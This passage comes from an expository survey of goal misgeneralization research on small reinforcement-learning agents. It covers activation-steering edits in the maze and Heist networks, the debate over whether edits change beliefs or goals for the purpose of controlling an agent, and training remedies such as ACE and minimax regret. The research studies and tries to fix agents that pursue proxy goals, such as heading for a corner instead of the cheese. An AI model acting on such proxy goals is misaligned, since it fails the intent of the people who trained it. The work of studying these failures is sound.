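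If his idea is right, a vector computed in one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in the same place. The team's results matched this: a vector from one maze worked in a differently shaped maze with cheese at the same position, but did nothing in a maze with cheese elsewhere. Vectors often still worked when the cheese was up to two squares away. In several mazes, the agent with the vector subtracted behaved exactly like an unedited agent in a maze without cheese. In at least one maze it didn't, so hiding the cheese is a good but incomplete description of what the edit does.

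Turner later tried the method on the other 2021 agents, which he had deliberately avoided looking at. He had recorded an 80 percent chance that it would clearly work on at least 7 of the 14, and it worked on nearly all of them. The exceptions were the agent trained with the cheese fixed in the corner, which had no cheese-seeking to remove, and the one trained on a 2-by-2 region, which pursued cheese too rarely to give a clear answer. Adding the vector did make the agent trained on a 6-by-6 region pursue cheese more in the one maze he describes, so the failure of addition to do this elsewhere may be a peculiarity of particular networks.

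### The top-right vector

A teammate objected that if the technique was as general as Turner hoped, the team should have found more than one such vector. Turner had already failed to find others in January. He gave himself a day to try again. After thinking for five minutes, he tried an idea he thought had a 30 percent chance of success, and it worked.

The idea used an observation of Grietzer's. In many mazes, walls cut off the extreme top-right corner of the grid, and when a path does lead there, the agent is more strongly drawn to that part of the maze. Turner therefore edited a maze $m$ to open such a path, called the result $m'$, and computed

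$$v_{\text{corner}} = A(m', c, s_0) - A(m, c, s_0).$$

(The formula in the main text of the paper has the mazes in the opposite order, but its appendix and Turner's post agree on this one.)

Adding this vector while the mouse moved through the original maze drew it toward the corner. In the example maze where the mouse normally stops in a dead end, it now went all the way up. A vector from one maze often worked in others, although a vector from a very small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger maze. When the team subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector together, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. The team was surprised that the two edits didn't interfere with each other.

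The vector had less effect in small mazes, and in some it had none. In the example maze, adding it at half strength had a minor effect and at full strength a strong one. At ten times full strength the agent still behaved fairly reasonably, but at twenty times its choices were useless. Subtracting the vector didn't make the agent avoid the corner, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why.

Grietzer's account of the cheese vector suggests why adding the corner vector has an effect but subtracting it does nothing. The corner vector comes from the difference between an open path and a wall, so it may signal to later layers that there is a path at the top right. In a maze without such a path, adding the vector would supply new information, while subtracting it would remove a signal that was already absent. Adding the cheese vector would be similarly redundant, because the network already detects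 the cheese. The team favored a different hypothesis, that the network represents how much priority to give the corner and the vector raises that priority. This hypothesis has more trouble explaining why subtraction does nothing.

Turner proposed that similar arithmetic could change the behavior of language models, and he soon turned to testing that.

### A belief or a goal?

The team described channel 55 as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter on the post by Mini and colleagues asked why it wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese should change such a belief, and it does move the pattern in the channel. On this reading, the edit to +5.5 gives the agent a false belief about the cheese's location without changing its goal, much as someone could redirect a real mouse by moving the smell of cheese.

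Turner replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as redirecting its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network's computation that draws the agent toward a target, which tracks the cheese if there is any. A channel that supplies the target is one part of that computation. He argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of parts that are not themselves motivations, so it shouldn't be surprising that no part looks like a motivation on its own. Another reply added that different channels seem to start different computations. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but channel 42 affects behavior only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel might therefore trigger the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions.

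The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler parts, but thought the distinction would matter for control. A maze agent that believes there is cheese in a corner will go to that corner. A more intelligent agent with complicated plans might do almost anything with a false belief, so someone who wanted to control it reliably would need to edit whatever plays the role of its values, not just its beliefs. Turner largely agreed. He didn't think redirecting an advanced AI in this way was very practical, and said he was more interested in how training produces goals.

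The commenter has the better case on the narrower question, and the team's own results support it. The channels track an object's position. Subtracting the cheese vector acts much like hiding the cheese, and adding it doesn't make the agent pursue cheese more strongly. None of the edits clearly changes the agent's drive to reach cheese without also changing its information about the maze. The paper's phrase "goal representations" is accurate if it means representations of where the goal is, but misleading if read to mean that the team found what makes cheese a goal for this agent.

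Judged by the maze it represents, an edited mouse that walks to an empty square is pursuing cheese competently, even though its path looks like a failure in the actual maze. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem in language models by assessing an agent's behavior relative to its internal beliefs as well as to the true state of its environment.

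Another commenter proposed a way to locate the boundary. Subtracting the cheese from the input image, pixel by pixel, would trivially remove it from view. Subtraction should also work in later layers as long as the network is still identifying what is in the picture, so the layer where it stops working would be where the agent has begun to plan its moves. Turner had tried subtracting the vector at every available layer, but only to choose one that looked interesting, and he didn't report where the effect ended.

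The team said it did not yet understand what the later layers do with the cheese's position. Later studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, got further with a different kind of network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identified representations of the network's plans and edited them to make it carry out particular ones. Edits to the player's route succeeded in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer, and edits to the boxes' routes in 56 to 81 percent. Control edits succeeded in about a third of cases at most. These edits change the agent's plan, whereas the edit to channel 55 changes its representation of where the cheese is. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) then explained how a Sokoban network builds such plans. Some of its channels hold a path, which the network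 extends step by step. Where the path meets an obstacle, a negative value appears and spreads backward along it, erasing the last few steps so that an alternative can replace them.

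## Two student projects: a course capstone on the maze and a master's thesis on Heist

Mini and colleagues left open how the later layers of the maze network turn the cheese's position into a move. Jan Betley studied those layers in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), his final project for ARENA, a six-week course in machine learning engineering for people who want to work on alignment. Betley had been a software developer for more than ten years before he moved into AI safety in 2023, according to MATS's profile *Jan Betley*. In *ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall listed his project among the capstones that particularly impressed them.

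Betley used the open-source tools from Mini's team and the same trained agent, the one that had only seen cheese in the top-right 5-by-5 region. Betley wanted to understand why the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

### Two mazes that differ by one wall

Betley made two mazes that differ only in the position of one wall. The mouse has to go up to get the cheese in the first maze and right in the second. A part of the network that computes the same numbers for both mazes can't be what distinguishes the two moves, but a part whose numbers differ a lot may be. Some activations vary widely from maze to maze whatever the right move is, so a systematic search would compare each difference with that activation's usual spread over a batch of random mazes.

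Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer was among those that differed most. Only two fully connected layers follow this layer, and they combine all the channels into the network's output. The channel's values are never negative, so Betley added them up. This discards their positions in the grid, but the only spatial pattern Betley could find was that high values occur near the mouse.

Rotating the pair of mazes gave eight mazes. The channel's sum was 36.7 and 35.3 in the two where the path to the cheese leads up, and at most 10.4 in the other six. Betley then tried random 25-by-25 mazes, 1,000 with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with it elsewhere. A high sum went with an upward path to the cheese in both groups, but much more reliably in the first, where a sum above 30 meant that the cheese was almost certainly up.

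### When "up" no longer leads to the cheese

The next test used only mazes where the mouse stood on the decision square and the channel's sum was above 30. Either the path to the cheese or the path to the top-right corner led up from there. Betley again used 1,000 mazes of each kind and recorded whether the mouse's most probable move was up.

| Which path leads up, and what the mouse does | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
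|---|---|---|
| Path to the cheese; mouse goes up | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Path to the cheese; mouse doesn't go up | 0% | 4.4% |
| Path to the corner; mouse goes up | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| Path to the corner; mouse doesn't go up | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The mouse goes up in 99.7 percent of the mazes in the first column and 95.1 percent of those in the second, so its response to a high sum hardly changes. Going up leads to the cheese in the training region but usually to the corner elsewhere. Betley concluded that the final layers treat a high value in channel 121 as a signal that the cheese is up, a rule that worked in training, and keep applying it where it no longer holds.

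The second column also suggests that something else in the network favors the corner. When the sum was high, the mouse went up 99 percent of the time if the corner was up, but only 89 percent of the time if the cheese was up. If channel 121 alone decided the move, the two figures should be about equal.

In the second column, the mouse takes the path to the cheese in about 35 percent of mazes, compared with the 71.4 percent that Mini's team found. The two results are compatible because Betley used only the largest mazes and kept only cases with a high "up" signal, which the corner is particularly likely to produce. Betley also cautioned that the difference between the columns is probably exaggerated, because the decision square tends to be closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region, and the comparison did not control for this.

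### Switching the channel off

The evidence so far was a correlation, so Betley tested whether the channel affects the mouse's moves by setting all the channel's values to zero and letting the agent play complete episodes. The cheese was in the bottom-right corner of every maze. Betley used mazes of 15 by 15 squares because the agent almost never finds cheese in that corner of the largest ones. The mouse starts at the bottom left, so it seldom needs to go up, and a signal that often sends it up should hinder it more than help. Betley therefore predicted that the edited agent would find the cheese more often.

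In 1,000 mazes, the original agent found the cheese 40 percent of the time and the edited agent 52 percent. Both agents found it in 36.6 percent of the mazes, only the edited agent in 15.7 percent, only the original in 3.5 percent, and neither in 42.2 percent. These figures add up to 98 percent, so one of them is probably slightly wrong, but a two-point error could not account for the improvement.

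The test is good evidence that channel 121 makes the mouse go up. The evidence would be stronger if Betley had also zeroed another channel as a control, much as Mini's team swapped eleven randomly chosen channels. Removing a tendency to go up helps when the cheese is at the bottom of the maze but would presumably hurt when it is at the top, so the edit did not repair the agent's goal. Betley likewise described the signal as harmful only "in this particular set of mazes."

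### Many small pushes

Channel 73 behaves much like channel 121 but signals "right." When the cheese was in the training region and channel 73's sum was above 30, the path to the cheese led right in 98 percent of mazes, and the mouse always took it. When the cheese was elsewhere, the path to the cheese led right in only 33 percent, but the mouse still went right in 98 percent. A symmetry is reasonable because up and right play equivalent roles in these mazes, but Betley thought the numbers were similar enough to warrant a third check of the code.

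Other channels appeared to signal left, down, or a combination such as "down or left." Betley interpreted the ten channels with the largest effect using the original pair of mazes and its rotations, but tested only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes, so the labels for the other eight are tentative.

Zeroing the 16 channels that seemed most important for the original pair changed the agent's behavior greatly, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. Betley took this to mean that the information is spread over many channels. The test is flawed because zero is a common value for some channels, such as 121, but not for others, such as 7, which normally stays between about 20 and 55. Setting a channel like 7 to zero gives the final layers an input they have never received, so the result may be poor evidence of what the channel normally does.

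From these results Betley hypothesized that many separate components across the network respond to different features of the image, and that each pushes for a particular move. In this account, some push toward the cheese and others toward the corner, the last layers add up the pushes, and the mouse follows the stronger total. A commenter pointed out that this is essentially shard theory, the idea that Turner had set out to test. Betley agreed that it fit well but hadn't had the theory in mind while writing, which makes the match a little more interesting than if the project had set out to confirm it.

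The hypothesis matches the behavior Mini's team measured. The farther the cheese was from the top-right corner, the less often channel 121 indicated the path to the cheese, and the less often the mouse went there. But a channel so close to the output should track the mouse's move fairly well whatever the reason for it. If an earlier layer already determines that the mouse will head for the corner, the "up" channel will rise when the corner is up. The title's claim to have localized goal misgeneralization is therefore too strong. Betley found where the failure becomes visible as a direction of movement, but the cause could lie anywhere between the input image and that layer. Betley in effect concedes this by saying the remaining question is why the components become active on the path to the corner.

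In a footnote, Betley offered what the post calls "a wild guess" about the answer. The agent may have learned early in training to go to the corner and only later to go to the cheese. Training stopped once the agent reached the cheese every time, before the older goal disappeared. Someone could test this by running copies of the network saved at different stages of training on the paired mazes. If the guess is right, the "up" channel should point to the corner in the early copies and increasingly to the cheese in the later ones.

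After a week of looking at mazes, Betley also noticed a regularity in how the game generates them. Squares with two even coordinates are always open, and squares with two odd coordinates are always walls. Only squares with one even and one odd coordinate vary between mazes, and from one of those the mouse can move along just one axis. The network might have learned separate mechanisms for horizontal and vertical corridors, and in a more irregular maze there might be no clean "go up" channel.

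### A game with four things to collect

The maze contains only one object, so it can't show how a network chooses among several. A later master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, examined that choice in Heist. Paul Colognese, one of Betley's two mentors, worked on an early version of the project.

In the hardest levels of Heist, the agent must collect a blue key, then a green one, then a red one. Each key opens the way to the next, and the red key opens the way to the gem. The student used a network with five convolutional layers, a third as many as the maze network has, so that there would be less to analyze. The student took the design from *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of CoinRun. This small network never learned to play well on the usual few hundred training levels, so the student trained it on an unlimited number of levels instead. After about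 800 million steps of training with PPO, its average reward was 9.99, essentially a perfect score. The student saved 60 checkpoints at equal intervals during training.

To test which object the agent would go to first if it could reach all of them, the student built a cross-shaped maze with no locks and placed the three keys and the gem at random, one in each arm. The agent went to the blue key first in 93 percent of trials, even though it could have gone straight to the gem.

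The keys-and-chests agent of 2021 also kept collecting keys it had no use for. The behavior may do less harm here, since an agent that picks up a useless key and then goes to the gem loses only time. But this is another case of an agent following an order that training always required, even though the reason for it is gone.

### The same channels for every object

The student first tested whether the network uses different channels for different objects. The agent walked through a T-shaped maze with an object at the end of one arm. At each step, the student made four versions of the image, one for each key and one for the gem, and recorded every channel's average activation for each version.

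The student found channels that were active for all four objects, but at different levels, whereas a dedicated blue-key channel would be active only for the blue key. As the agent moved, each such channel's activation curves for the four objects rose and fell together, with a fairly constant gap between them. The average correlation between curves was 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in the later layer conv4a.

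Those correlations are less impressive than they look, because the four images at each step show the same maze and mouse position and differ only in one small object. Most of the network's activity should therefore rise and fall together anyway. The gap between the curves is more informative, because it shows that a channel's average level depends on which object is present.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

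If the activation level matters, raising or lowering it might change the agent's target. The student added the same number to every activation in a layer while the agent played in the cross-shaped maze. This is cruder than the cheese vector, which shifts each activation by its own amount.

Adding 4.8 throughout conv4a made the agent go to the green key first in 94 percent of trials, about as often as it had gone to the blue key without the edit. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 percent. At these extremes, the agent more often failed to reach any object, but it could generally still navigate. Several other methods, including edits modeled on the cheese vector, worked much less well.

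The method also worked in the other convolutional layers, though with no obvious pattern. In conv2a, adding just 0.30 steered the agent reliably, sending it to the red key in 75 percent of trials, whereas in conv4a steering it to the red key took a large negative offset. The gem was the hardest target. Offsets in the first layer sent the agent to it in 50 percent of trials, compared with about 12 percent in conv2a and 3 percent in conv4a. Nobody could have predicted these values, so anyone using the method has to try many offsets.

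### Regions marked with negative values

The student based the explanation for the steering on activations over whole episodes. The average activation in several channels jumped each time the agent collected something. In channel 18 of conv4a, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end.

A map of the channel shows why. Its values are strongly negative along the corridors that the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects a key, the values around that key's position rise to nearly zero, which the student calls spatial gating. Many regions are negative early in a level, so the average is low, but few are still negative by the end. Adding a positive number to the whole layer therefore makes the activations look like those of a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key comes next.

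This account fits the shift from blue to green, but it doesn't explain why a negative offset leads to the red key. Lower values should resemble an even earlier stage, when the blue key is still the target. The student suggested that some kind of wraparound might be responsible but was unsure.

The stronger test of spatial gating left most of the layer unchanged. The student clamped the activations in chosen regions to zero, holding them there at every step whatever the network computed. The maze stayed the same, and the agent could still walk anywhere. With three arms of the cross clamped, the agent went to the object in the fourth arm in every trial. When the student shuffled the objects, it still avoided the clamped arms. By removing channels from the edit one at a time, the student found that 13 of the layer's 32 channels were enough to produce this avoidance every time. Leaving out one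 more could lower the success rate by as much as 25 percent.

The student describes the negative values in two ways, as marking places worth visiting and as suppressing later objectives until the agent is ready to pursue them. The clamping result favors the first description. If negative values held the agent back from a region, setting them to zero should have made the region more attractive, but the agent avoided it.

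### What simple classifiers could read

The student also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a layer's activations. One probe was trained to predict the current target, and another to predict the direction in which the agent should move.

| Layer, from input to output | Target identified | Direction identified |
|---|---|---|
| conv1a | 20% | 25% |
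| conv2a | 97% | 43% |
| conv3a | 99% | 64% |
| conv4a | 98% | 52% |
| First fully connected layer | 88% | 63% |
| Second fully connected layer | 77% | 67% |
| Third fully connected layer | 20% | 21% |

The student took these figures to show that the convolutional layers work out the target and the fully connected layers then turn it into a movement. The claim about the convolutional layers is well supported, but the one about the fully connected layers is less clear, because a probe could read the direction from conv3a almost as well as from any later layer.

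A low score in the table may mean only that the probe failed to find information the layer contains. The probe for direction scores at chance in the last layer, although the network is about to choose a move there and must contain that information in some form. In conv1a, the probe for the whole layer could not identify the target, but the student found individual channels there that detected a blue key, a red key or the gem with over 90 percent accuracy. A probe with access to the whole layer should have been able to use those channels.

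Those detectors also limit the claim about shared channels, because the network begins with separate channels for at least some of the objects and the sharing appears in later layers.

### The check with sparse autoencoders

Another possible explanation for the shared channels is that the Heist network stores "blue key" and "green key" as separate features but spreads each over many channels. Someone who looked at one channel at a time would then see a mixture and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't separate the objects. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of AI systems that control robots, notes that the individual numbers in a network's activations can be hard to interpret because each may represent several features at once.

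A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train to undo such mixing. Its first half, the encoder $E$, converts a layer's activations $h$ into a list of features $z$, usually longer than the original list of activations. Its second half, the decoder $D$, tries to rebuild $h$ from $z$. Training makes the following quantity small:

$$\|D(z) - h\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|z\|_1, \qquad z = E(h) \ge 0.$$

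The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second sums the features' values, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each situation with only a few active features, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty. The hope is that a feature active in only a few similar situations will have a single, recognizable meaning. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this objective on another game-playing agent, with an extra term that makes the features useful for predicting the agent's actions.

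The student trained five autoencoders on each of two layers, conv3a and conv4a, with four times as many features as the layer has channels. With the reconstructions, the agent's performance was 102 percent of the original for conv3a and 99.6 percent for conv4a. The student then put all four objects at the ends of different arms of a maze, set one channel or one feature to a chosen value at a single location, and recorded where the agent went. In the original network, the same channel could send the agent to different objects depending on the value. The autoencoder's features behaved in much the same way. The results did not suggest separate features for the four objects, and the student concluded that the network really does share its channels among them.

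This is reasonable evidence, but the student's word "confirmed" is too strong. We would also expect near-perfect reconstruction if $\beta$ were too small. With four features available per channel and little pressure to use only a few, an autoencoder could largely copy the original channels, and its features would then show the same sharing simply because they were copies. Knowing how many features were active at a time would help rule this out. The edits were also extreme. Most of those that redirected the agent used values above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal values.

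### Dedicated channels and shared ones

Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that track the cheese, while the Heist network appears to use the same channels for every object. The student suggested that networks with one goal may represent it differently from networks with several. That is possible, but the maze has no other object for the cheese channels to respond to, so they might also have tracked keys and gems if there had been any. The networks also differ in depth, game and training levels, any of which could matter. Training the five-layer network on Maze, or the 15-layer one on Heist, would help separate these explanations.

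Betley's channels differ from the cheese channels and the gated regions, which correspond to places in the maze. Channel 121, for example, corresponds to a move. The cheese channels are also much earlier in the same network. Together, the two maze projects suggest that the network first locates the cheese and later encodes the direction to move, but neither project traced the computation between these steps.

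Each student studied a single trained network, so their results show that a network trained this way can behave as they describe, but not how often others do. Turner tried the cheese vector on the other 2021 agents and found that it worked on nearly all of them. The findings about channel 121 and spatial gating haven't yet been repeated on other agents. Repeating them matters because Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the random seed could reverse an agent's preference.

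Most of the thesis's results also come from one of its 60 checkpoints. The student found spatial gating at other checkpoints too, but the roles of particular channels drift as training continues. Spatial gating therefore holds for this training run, but the list of 13 channels may apply only to that one checkpoint.

The edits support different conclusions depending on how far they move the network from its normal activity. An offset of 4.8 is well within the range over which channel 18 varies in one episode, but in ordinary play the other channels never all shift by that amount at once. The offset experiments show that such a shift can redirect the agent, and the student accepted that it may do so through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. The same doubt applies to the large edit to channel 55 in the maze network. Zeroing channel 121 and clamping regions in Heist are better tests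 of what the networks ordinarily do, because zero is a common value in both. Even then, only the individual values are normal, since three arms of a Heist level would never look finished during play while their keys were still in them.

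## Attempts to make the agent learn the intended goal

Varying the coin's position in as few as 2 percent of training levels made the CoinRun agents much more likely to pursue the coin, but the experimenters had to know beforehand that the position mattered. Later remedies are meant to work without that knowledge, so they can be compared by how much of it they still need.

### Two candidate rewards and one bit of advice

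In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore levels with misplaced coins but gave it no reward in those levels. Their algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is proprietary, and two of the five authors worked at the company Aligned AI.

The agent first trained for 200 million steps on ordinary levels, as in 2021. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, while the program stored the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these unlabeled images with the training images, which were labeled by whether a reward had followed, and produced two candidate reward functions. One rewarded the agent for reaching the right end of the level, and the other for getting the coin.

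Armstrong and colleagues don't publish the details of how ACE finds its candidates, but they relate it to a family of methods called diversification. In one such method, DivDis, a single network makes several predictions for each image. Training pushes every prediction to be correct on the labeled images and penalizes the predictions for carrying information about each other on the unlabeled ones. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "the agent has reached the coin" and "the agent has reached the right end" predict the reward equally well. Only the unlabeled images can distinguish the two, and the penalty pushes the network to separate them.

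To choose between the candidates, a person looks at two images, one that scores highly under each, and picks the one that shows the intended goal. This choice supplies a single bit of information. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward. Without human advice, a "prudent" version of the agent maximizes the average of the two candidates instead. The team tested the agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

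| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above the script |
|---|---|---|
| Script that always heads right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The standard agent's 59.13 percent looks high for an agent that supposedly ignores coins. To test whether it sought coins or only ran into them, the team wrote the script in the first row, which switches randomly between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The script can't seek anything, yet it did almost as well. Armstrong and colleagues thought the standard agent's small lead could come from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. They then watched it play and saw it run past coins. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

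The 2021 test with an invisible coin was a cleaner control because it compared an agent with itself, whereas the script also differs from the standard agent in skill. But luck does not easily explain the ACE agent's behavior. In the level where the standard agent stayed at the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stopped short of a group of monsters, while the ACE agent jumped straight to a coin near them. These two levels were selected, but the behavior in them is consistent with the scores.

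The prudent agent may score lower because it has to travel farther, which gives it more chances to die or get stuck. Touching the coin normally ends the level, so an agent can collect both candidate rewards only by running to the end first and then coming back for the coin.

The best ACE agent still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels, although the paper's subtitle is "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation". The team didn't report how often an agent trained with real rewards in such levels would get the coin, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the agent's goal and how much from its skill. The agent may also have kept some of its old goal. Brown and Young found that goals learned early in training persist through later stages, and the ACE agent's extra training was only a two-thousandth as long as its original training. With 50,000 test levels, the random choice of levels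 should change each score by less than half a percentage point. A new training seed could change it more, but the team reports only one score for each kind of agent.

Users don't have to tell ACE that the coin and the right end of the level are the two possible goals, but they do have to supply levels where the coin is somewhere other than the right end, and the difference has to be visible in the stored images. They also have to recognize the intended goal in a picture, which is easy for a coin but would be harder if the goal weren't visible in a single scene, or if there were dozens of candidates instead of two.

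### Training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short

Ordinary training maximizes the average return, so rare levels have little influence on it. In a paper at the 2025 RLC conference, Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to give these levels more weight. David Krueger from the 2021 team was a coauthor, and the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge partly supported Abdel Sadek's work.

Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. The agent's regret in that level is the gap between the best possible return and its own:

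$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Training for minimax expected regret means looking for the policy that achieves

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big],$$

where $\Lambda$ is a mix of levels. An adversary, which is a second process running alongside the agent's training, chooses the mix on which the agent falls furthest short, and the agent trains on that mix.

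Suppose 999 of every 1,000 training mazes have the cheese in the corner, and the best possible return in every maze is 0.9. An agent that always goes to the corner and stays there gets 0.9 in 999 mazes and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.8991. Learning to find the cheese everywhere would add only 0.0009, so training that ends within 0.001 of the optimum could stop there. But the agent's regret is 0 in the 999 mazes and 0.9 in the other. An adversary that maximizes regret will choose only mazes like that one, where the same mistake lowers the average return by 0.9, 1,000 times as much as before.

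Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any other mix of levels from the same game. If the agent can see the whole level, one policy can be optimal in every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy with regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mix therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every other mix, including the one it meets after training.

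The subtraction in the definition of regret matters because it gives unsolvable mazes zero regret, since no policy could do better in them. The team also tried an adversary that looked for levels with the lowest return, regardless of what return was possible. About 80 percent of the levels it collected were mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, and the agents learned little even about ordinary mazes.

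### How the adversary finds rare levels

The adversary keeps a collection of 4,096 levels. In some rounds it draws new levels from the ordinary generator, lets the agent play them without learning, and keeps those with the highest estimated regret. In other rounds the agent trains on levels from the collection. This method is called prioritized level replay. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of levels in the collection. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls or the mouse's starting square but not the cheese, so it could make more of the rare mazes already in the collection but could not create the first one.

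The adversary also needs the best possible return. In some runs, the program calculated it exactly, which in a maze only requires finding the shortest path to the cheese. In others, it used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. This estimate is available in any game, but it is too low if the agent has never played the level well.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the methods on their corner maze, on keys and chests, and on a new maze in which the cheese normally lies on a dish. They based the new maze on the 2021 experiment in which an agent had to choose between color and shape. The agent's input marks the dish's position in six grids and the cheese's in one, which makes the dish easier to learn as a cue. When they gave the dish a single grid too, even ordinary training was fairly robust, so the failure in this game depended partly on a bias they had built in.

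In the corner maze, ordinary training needed displaced cheese in about 10 percent of levels, while every regret-based method succeeded at 1 percent and some succeeded below that. In the dish game, ordinary training already worked at 1 percent, and regret-based training worked at even lower percentages. ACCEL with exact regret did best. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero percentage tested, down to one level in 100,000.

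Training for longer was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. At a share of 0.1 percent in the dish game, ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seeking agents after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. Regret-based runs take about twice as long for the same number of training steps, though, because the agent also has to play the levels the adversary is considering.

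### Where minimax regret still failed

Simple replay became less reliable as the informative levels got rarer, and the team's settings suggest why. If each drawing round produces 256 new levels, a full run of replay in the corner maze draws roughly 3 million. If one in 1,000 has displaced cheese, there are about 3,000 such levels, enough to fill most of the collection. At one in 100,000, there are only about 30. The adversary can train the agent on those 30 repeatedly, but they cover few of the possible cheese positions. ACCEL can make many different mazes from each one.

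In the keys-and-chests environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. When keys are plentiful and chests scarce, an agent seldom opens the chests quickly by chance, so its best result so far is a poor estimate of the best possible return. The adversary then underestimates the regret in exactly the levels that would correct the agent, and ACCEL's ability to copy levels helps it collect more of the wrong ones. Exact regret solved the problem, but it requires calculating the best possible return, which is feasible in few tasks outside small games.

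The team tested agents in one maze, placing the cheese on each of 122 squares in turn. Some agents that did well on most squares still failed to get the cheese in a few positions.

The guarantee also becomes weaker if the agent can't see the whole level, as in CoinRun. If two levels look the same at the start but require opposite moves, no policy can do its best in both, so some regret always remains. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that once the agent reaches the lowest achievable regret bound, the adversary will present only levels where regret can't fall further. The agent may then stop learning even though it could still improve on other levels.

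The method doesn't require anyone to identify the proxy goal, but it does need a level generator that sometimes separates the proxy from the intended goal, and a reward that remains correct when this happens. The standard CoinRun generator never separates the two, so the adversary would have nothing to find. In a further experiment, ACCEL succeeded even when the generator always put the cheese in the corner, but only after the team had allowed ACCEL's edits to move the cheese. Deciding to make the cheese movable takes less insight than suspecting that the agent is heading for the corner. A designer could routinely make every object movable, but could still overlook something that never varies.

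The three games and three others are available in *jaxgmg*, an open-source library on GitHub. On an ordinary laptop, it runs the corner maze at about 3.2 million steps per second when the agent's input is a grid of yes-or-no values, or 50,000 when the input is color images. The library is a work in progress, according to its documentation.

### When the agent can only ask for help

Regret has nothing to amplify if none of the available training levels separates the two goals. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. In 1,000 test levels, the first agent could let the expert choose its next move whenever a situation seemed unfamiliar.

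The team tried using five measures of how unsure the agent was about its next move, and a detector for unusual observations, to decide when it should ask an expert for help. Help always increased the number of coins collected, as expected when an expert makes some of the moves. But no method did better than asking equally often at random moments, and the five uncertainty measures did worse. By those measures, the agent was most often unsure at the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked for help when a misplaced coin came into view.

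To see how well asking an expert for help could work, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. The first, which saw the game image, asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The second saw only the activations in the agent's second-to-last layer. It asked more often when no coin was visible (13.4 percent) than when one was (6.1 percent), and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often lay.

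Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, but their evidence supports this only for the layer they used. A layer so close to the output may keep only what the agent needs to choose its moves, and *Understanding RL Vision* had found a coin detector in a much earlier layer of another CoinRun network. A warning system might therefore work better with access to earlier layers. Having the agent ask an expert for help requires no prior knowledge of how the goals differ, but the expert has to know the intended goal and be available whenever the agent asks.

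### Reading the rule from a decision tree

All of these methods correct or supervise the policy from outside. Marton (2026) instead used a policy simple enough for a person to read, in a case study in the University of Mannheim doctoral thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. The case study first appeared in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024).

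A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is lava in the square ahead. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. These trees are hard to train by reward because training makes small adjustments, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't change gradually. Researchers therefore often train a neural network first and then fit a tree to its behavior, but the tree may not match the network it is meant to explain.

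Marton's method, SYMPOL, trains the tree directly with PPO. For each question in the tree, the program calculates a smooth score between 0 and 1 and rounds it to a yes or a no. It ignores the rounding when calculating how to adjust the tree, so small changes in the score can still guide learning. The critic remains an ordinary neural network, but this doesn't make the policy harder to read.

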